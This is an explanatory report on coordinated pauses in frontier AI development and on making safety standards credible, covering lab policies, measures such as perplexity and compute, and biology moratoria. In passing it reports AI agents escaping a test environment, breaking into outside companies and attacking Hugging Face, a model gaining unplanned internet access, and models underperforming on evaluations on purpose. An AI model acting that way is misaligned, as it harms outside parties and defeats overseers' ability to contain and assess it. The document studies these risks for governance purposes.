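# Coordinated AI development pauses as a way to agree safety standards, and how to make the standards credible

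## What a coordinated pause is, and why it is tied to safety standards

A coordinated pause in AI development is an agreement or scheme under which several companies stop specified work on frontier models under the same conditions. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers or labs. A developer trains a model by running a vast amount of computation over text and other data. This produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The developer then deploys the model, either inside the company or to customers. A pause may cover training, deployment or both.

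The idea of a coordinated pause reached a wide public through an open letter in 2023, and AI developers took it up in 2026. By then the main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reported that the company's model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and called for a way to slow or stop development jointly. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

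Many people who want a pause also want common safety standards. A safety standard is a written set of requirements, common to all developers, that an outsider can use to determine whether any developer complies. Much of a standard for frontier models would consist of requirements for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a test might check whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Standards can come from governments or from a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry funds and joins. It writes rules for its members and enforces them, with or without a government supervisor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI.

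### Why the pause and the standard need each other

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded in June that one company could pause more easily than many, but that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The company therefore attached conditions to its support for a pause. The main one, which Fortune (2026) quoted, is that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to "agree to stop under the same conditions". Quartz (2026) reported that each lab would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

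Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates individual from collective restraint in an essay on restraining AI development. Individual restraint is what one developer can exercise on its own, while collective restraint is what several exercise because of some interaction between them or because a government makes them. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down to work on safety for as long as its advantage lasts, which may not be long if everyone is racing. A developer can also drop out of the race, but the remaining companies would still pose the risk that worried the one that left.

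Companies do sometimes pause alone. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the summer of 2026 that his company had paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently manage some pauses to repair its own safeguards, but it can't hold back the frontier this way, since neither pause bound anyone else.

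Even if no leading developer feared losing ground, and each could see that the others had stopped training, a pause would need an exit condition, a statement of what a developer must show before it may resume paused work. Without one, the developer most confident in its own methods would want to resume first, and the others would have no agreed text to hold it to. The pause would either end when the least patient developer left or continue with no stated reason to end. If it did end, the public would have no particular reason to trust the next generation of models more than the last. An exit condition that applies to every developer is already a small safety standard.

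Even a strict, permanent halt to AI development, which might seem to need no exit condition, would need rules about what work is allowed and somebody to apply them. Carlsmith points out that restraining AI development requires deciding what may go ahead as well as what must stop, because a halt is usually meant to give safety research time to catch up, and some of that research involves building and running AI systems. For companies within one country, he prefers regulation that makes it illegal to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards.

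Standards also depend on a pause, because they take time to write and developers keep releasing more powerful models in the meantime. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. It therefore supported a long laboratory trial. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. If companies take that long to agree on standards, they will be setting them for models they have already replaced.

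### Three different things that people call a pause

The word covers at least three arrangements, and arguments about one of them often get aimed at another.

One kind of coordinated pause gives developers time to draft safety standards that don't yet exist. The 2023 letter asked for this kind of pause. Such a pause starts on a set date or after an event, and doesn't require anyone to fail a test. Its success depends on whether it ends with an agreed text.

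Another kind is a pause under a standard, where the rules are set first and work stops if a developer reaches a stated level of danger without the required safeguards. The most detailed working model is a company's own rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic would test its models against capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stricter safeguards. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and bring in stricter protections known as ASL-3. If it couldn't do so at once, it would look for stopgaps that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.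 Meanwhile, it would compare any new model in training with the one that had triggered the rule, and if the new model was at least as capable, it would "pause training" until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Such a pause may never happen. The rule is mainly useful because it makes a developer build the safeguards early, and Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests before it activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

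The remaining arrangement is a general slowdown, or pacing, in which development continues more slowly. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. He still wants the industry to slow down enough to steer AI's development. In an earlier essay, which the Associated Press covered in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), he argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage, and might gain a good deal of safety, by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

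In that essay, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development but announced a pause in Anthropic's releases, which only delays putting products on sale. Headlines that call both a "pause" could confuse readers. The distinction between slowing down and pausing also matters for standards. A slowdown needs only an agreed speed limit, although somebody still has to define speed and measure it. A pause under a standard can't begin until the standard exists.

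### Why a company's own policy is not a standard

Some AI developers already have company safety policies, which are their own published rules for testing and safeguarding their models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic hoped from the start that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation, and to some extent they have. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, now require developers to create and publish such frameworks.

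Two developers can each follow their own safety framework and still give the public quite different levels of protection. Some companies have built filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons requests, but others have not. When Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier developer publishing structured explanations of why it had decided to go ahead with a model.

Each company also writes its own rules and judges whether it has met them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the safeguards were good enough. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting an outside trust. About once a year, a third party reviewed whether the company had followed the policy's procedures, but reviewed nothing else. Anthropic tightened this a little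 in April 2026 by allowing the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026).

The same log contains a small example of what happens when a developer judges itself. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. That may well be right, but under a common standard, a developer that missed a deadline could not extend it on its own.

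A larger example concerns AI that does AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the point where a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that the judgement was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had two alternative tests. The first was whether the company's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The second was whether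 progress had doubled, or looked set to double, for reasons plausibly related to automation. Each rewording may be an improvement, but a rival that wanted to follow the same rule as Anthropic would have had to decide which version to follow. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most important of these revisions was version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with two lists. The first contains the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, including keeping its existing ASL-3 protections.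 The second contains the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights. These measures are more numerous and harder to carry out, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused to put safeguards in place while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the accompanying announcement, it named further pressures. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened its case for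 asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the stronger safeguards also looked out of reach for any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's policy still includes some duty to delay, in an appendix. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. The policy requires no delay when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless, which is the case most people have in mind when they talk about a race. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees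 fit, as any company can.

Anthropic may have given up less than the headlines suggested, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain a commitment one won't follow. They still count the change as a loss, because breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny, and honoring it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced as compensation.

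Anthropic's argument may be sound, convenient, or both. One of its executives told *Time*, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and any competitor could say the same about Anthropic. If the argument is sound, it applies to every developer, so no company can dependably promise to stop on its own, and developers have to make the promise jointly. Anthropic accepts this in the same document, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors might do some of this on a voluntary basis until governments provide such an arrangement.

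### The order of the task

A working arrangement requires a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first decisions set the terms: what starts a pause, which work stops, for how long, and what ends it. Rival developers then have to join, and each needs a way to confirm that the others are complying. Because they are competitors agreeing to hold back their products, they also have to stay within competition law. It makes sense to decide who writes the standard only after these steps, and developers and their critics already disagree about who should. Whoever writes it must turn general aims such as "a strong argument for safety" into requirements that a developer can fail. Finally, people with enough access to discover a failure and enough independence to report it must check the developers' compliance.

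## Setting the terms of a pause: trigger, scope, length and exit

A pause agreement has to settle what starts the pause, what work stops, how long the pause lasts and what ends it. Most proposals since 2023 settle only one or two of these terms and leave the rest for later negotiation. The terms left open are usually the ones developers would dispute.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared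 safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

No developer paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

Even willing developers would have struggled to apply these terms. The trigger was a date, which nobody could dispute. But the scope depended on comparing how powerful models were, and developers can't know how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. The signatories set a minimum length but no maximum, and they didn't say who would decide whether the protocols were good enough. After six months, labs could have disagreed about whether the protocols were finished or worthless, and each could have reasonably cited the letter in support.

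Dario Amodei makes a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compares studying their misbehaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, but a weaker one against the letter, whose main purpose was to write protocols and find people to audit them. Neither task required a dangerous model, and the industry still hadn't finished either more than three years later.

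### A pause that begins with a failed test

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, replaced the date with a test result. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
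3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. It also adds controls, such as releasing the model in stages.
5. Work resumes only when the developer can show that it has reached a safety threshold.

The scope goes well beyond training. Participants must be able to restrict a model after release, so they couldn't publish the weights of frontier models, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. The conditions for ending a pause are also deliberately stricter than those for starting one. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold above the danger threshold, perhaps with a broader and more demanding set of tests, so that a developer whose model narrowly failed couldn't resume by narrowly passing.

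They don't say where either threshold should lie or what makes one model "similar" to another. They call the danger threshold one of the most important and hardest parts of the scheme. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easy to agree to when "sufficiently" isn't quantified.

Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

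| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
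| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor, under a law | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because it needs neither a contract nor a law. Developers publish their test results before releasing a model, outsiders comment, and if the results look bad enough, the criticism may force a pause. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions, because a developer that tests itself can, deliberately or not, test in a way that keeps its model below the threshold for a pause, and the public may lose interest if pauses are rare.

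Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other, and a panel of experts settles disputes. Alternatively, each developer could promise an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum that it will pause, and the body could make pausing a condition of membership. This might carry less competition-law risk than a deal between rivals. Either way, a developer with a very profitable model might break the contract and pay the penalty.

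Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. A single organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and its access to the models would also let it see some of what happens during a pause. But developers would be letting an outsider make a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. Testing also carries some risk, because an evaluator has to try to provoke the dangerous behaviour it is looking for. In 2023 only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), seemed able to do the job. METR now evaluates models for several leading developers.

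They think pausing should eventually be required by law, because that is the only version in which a democratically accountable body takes part in the decision. But it is also the slowest version to set up, and developers would lobby over every definition.

Developers could be tempted to abuse a test-based trigger in ways that a calendar date wouldn't allow. A developer with a lead could falsely report a danger to hold its rivals in place. One that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up, especially if several auditors used different tests and any one of them could stop the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that faking a danger would require several teams to keep quiet. That seems plausible for an outright fake, but these measures would do less about a company that publicised an honest but borderline result at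 a convenient moment.

### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Two of the best-known documents of 2026 call for the ability to pause AI development but set no terms for a pause. Anthropic's June essay, published by its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, dealt mainly with who would have to stop and how they could check on one another. It also gave a reason for stopping together that has little to do with commercial advantage, which is that a pause by one company "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name). If the purpose is public deliberation, passing a technical test can't be the only condition for ending the pause.

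The July petition by AI companies' staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is even more careful. It has 1,386 signatories so far and asks only for help in developing "the technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. The signatories say that industry and society may need the option to buy time, and that the tools to do so don't exist. They name no trigger, length or exit, and commit themselves to nothing. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Anthropic endorsed the statement, saying that its own June research supported the conclusion, in a message that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

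Amodei's September essay comes closer to setting terms. In his view, the trigger has already occurred. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also points to the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, along with other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Training would continue, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical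 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei within hours, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is more critical, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. A slowdown can help the leader stay ahead even if nobody intends it to, which is a subtler problem than the dishonest pauses that Alaga and Schuett feared.

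*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project a few days after the staff statement, supplies the kind of detail the statement lacked. It suggests that the US government could begin by temporarily pausing improvements to all frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce this, the government might require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. This is a practical way to define scope because inspectors need only check what the chips are doing, and companies keep their revenue. The group regards this pause as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

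In his second essay, published in November, Amodei recommended a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

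| Proposal | What starts it | What stops | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Publication of the letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Audited protocols, with nobody named to approve them |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Training, deployment and related research, for that model and similar ones | As long as the repair takes | A safety threshold higher than the danger threshold |
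| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A government order | All improvement of frontier models | Until better rules are ready | Rules under which training can resume |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Faster progress and a serious incident, both already seen | Nothing outright, though capabilities grow more slowly | Ideally long enough to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators confirm that each model has adequate safeguards |
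| Amodei, November 2026 | A significantly more capable model | Use of that model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | The period runs out |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Models reach an agreed limit | Going past the limit | Until safeguards are ready | Adequate safeguards for the next step |

Every option except the waiting period requires somebody to decide that safeguards or rules are good enough before the pause ends. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training or releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but doubts that the process can avoid contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks precisely. Even the waiting period requires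 a measure at the start to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed such a measure. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He thinks the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, models that predict better should have greater underlying ability.

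A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Take the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and call it p. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07, and the perplexity is about 2.9. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely options. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so its log-perplexity is 0.74 and its perplexity is 2.1. Most of the improvement came from the third token, which had the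 lowest probability under both models.

OpenAI's models have already moved through much of that range. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that interval includes a perplexity of 2, at which the model is on average about as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.73, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). The article also quotes Pachocki as admitting that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The best argument for the measure is probably that a sharp drop in perplexity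 might warn developers of abilities they haven't thought to look for, which a test for one specific ability, such as bioweapons knowledge, can't do.

Suppose the labs agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 without new safeguards. Their time to prepare would depend on how fast it was falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.73 to 0.70 would take about 16 months at the old rate and about ten weeks at the new one. A limit of this kind on ability therefore guarantees no particular amount of time for writing standards.

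Developers would also have to compute the score in the same way. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of its own code, kept out of training. Rivals can't use that set unless OpenAI shares it, and once shared, it may end up in somebody's training data. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Two models might assign the same probability to a whole file, but if one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the first could score 0.9 per token and the second 0.6. Developers would therefore have to compute the score per character or per byte, on hidden text held by an independent party.

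Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones.

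Pachocki's post supports the first objection, since he writes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, doesn't reduce its perplexity. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do when given time to think. A developer under a limit would want to game its score so that it looks worse than it should, and leaving some code out of the training data might be enough. The third objection worries me more as a practical problem for anyone drafting an agreement than as a technical one.

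If a limit exempts reinforcement learning, developers will shift effort to it. OpenAI was worried enough about some of its own reinforcement learning to suspend it in August.

### Training compute and capability tests

The obvious alternative to perplexity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this figure roughly before training starts, so a compute limit can block a training run in advance. But compute is a poor guide to ability. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right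 measure for pacing but prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Compute may work better as a limit on research than as a limit on single models. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations, since otherwise they could get outsiders to do the restricted work. The same split would apply to every company, so a government would find it hard to use the rule against one it disliked.

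Capability evaluations measure something closer to the danger, but they are the easiest of the three to argue about. Developers may disagree over which tests matter, train their models to pass them, or have a model underperform on purpose. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret test questions and long evaluations that involve people at several stages. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

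Regulators could go further and limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover to about 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%, which suggests how bad the group thinks the alternative is. In the same document, the group called risk-based rules the ideal regime if governments could run them competently. By December, Lifland was advising against basing the pace of development on safety cases for now, and recommended capping research compute instead.

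The trigger for a pause and the condition for ending it can use different measures. The trigger has to work early and leave little to argue about, so an easily measured number such as research compute or perplexity suits it, even if it sometimes stops a harmless model. The exit condition has to show that a particular danger is under control, which no general score can do. For example, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 is just as capable after its developer has installed good safeguards as before.

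### How single companies have paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

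The September pause had a clear trigger and a fault to repair, which helps explain why 11 days were enough. OpenAI was right to include evaluations in the pause, given Alaga and Schuett's warning that testing for a dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous. But OpenAI, which had the accident, also decided when it had done enough to resume. OpenAI says it lost real competitive ground because of the pause, 凤凰网 reports, and complains that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to the same standards.

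No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale research continued. It also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although the response to such a short delay is little evidence of how investors would react to a long one.

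Lifland and his colleagues put both measures into their model of AI progress. They estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day waiting period had a larger effect in the model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement to an AI model, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

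These are medians from very wide distributions, and the forecasts rest on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. The contrast between the two measures is more believable than any of the numbers. The pretraining delay holds up one run while researchers keep finding better methods, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model and interrupts the use of each model to help build the next.

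### Whether a pause only stores up progress

Critics of pauses sometimes argue that developers would save their progress for later. Alaga and Schuett call this discontinuous scaling. If a pause confined developers to small models, they could spend it inventing better training techniques. Once they regained full computing power, the improvements would combine, and capabilities might jump further and faster than regulators expected. The AI Futures Project adds that companies could prepare training data in advance and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Companies could also keep buying chips.

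The critics are largely right about narrow pauses if Lifland's estimate is roughly accurate. On his estimate, a six-week pause would cause a delay of only two to three days, because Anthropic would make up about 93–95% of the time by continuing its research. A six-month pause that let all research continue might be worse than no pause, because a calm half-year could be followed by a sudden jump in capabilities.

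Alaga and Schuett reply that the restrictions must slow capabilities research itself, not only deployment. This is harder than stopping a training run because safety research often makes models more useful too. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and compute that safety researchers may use during a pause and capping the capability gains their work may produce. The AI Futures Project would instead have companies publish their safety research. A company that presented capabilities research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the result with its competitors.

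The way a pause ends can also limit the jump. If all work resumes at once, the improvements developers have saved up all take effect together. Under limits like those OpenAI proposes, a developer with saved improvements would reach the next limit sooner, but would still have to show better safeguards before going past it.

Some storing-up may be acceptable if people use the pause well. Alaga and Schuett expect safety research to be unusually productive during a pause, because researchers would be studying a real model that had just shown itself to be dangerous. Amodei makes a similar point about today's models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". By that reasoning, the best time to pause is late, when the models are most informative and the next step is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project agrees that time is worth most at that stage, but sees one reason to spend more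 of it earlier, which is that holding capabilities down limits what a competitor can steal where developers can't yet protect their models from theft.

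## Research moratoria that were used to write rules

Biologists have much more experience than AI developers of stopping work to agree rules. Since 1974, scientists or the governments that fund them have halted some kinds of genetic and virus research at least four times. The first halt led to rules that have lasted half a century, but the later ones ran longer than planned and settled less.

| Pause | Trigger | Who had to stop | Length | Rules that followed | Who enforced them |
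|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A warning from researchers, before any accident | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | Seven months | US guidelines of 1976 | Research funders |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Two laboratories made bird flu spread between ferrets | The researchers who signed, voluntarily | A year, instead of the planned 60 days | Separate national rules, including a US funding framework | National regulators and funders |
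| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Accidents in US government laboratories | Researchers seeking US federal money | Three years | A review framework for risky proposals | The US health department |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function research, from 2025 | An executive order | Researchers with US federal money | More than a year | A ban on federal funding | Federal funding agencies |

### Recombinant DNA

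By 1973 biologists could cut and join DNA from two different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, inside a bacterium. They usually used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year worried that a dangerous gene might escape the laboratory this way, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy appointed a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg.

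The committee replied in July 1974 with a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a body to write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting early the next year.

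These terms were more specific than those of the 2023 letter on AI. The list defined experiments by what went into them, so a biologist could tell before starting whether an experiment was covered. The committee also named who should write the rules and roughly when everyone would meet again. The condition for ending the moratorium was less specific, since scientists were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The 11 signatories, several of whom were doing this kind of research, admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

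In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the meeting had agreed most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. They described four levels of risk, and at the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out, and the laboratory incinerated the exhaust air from its safety cabinets. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

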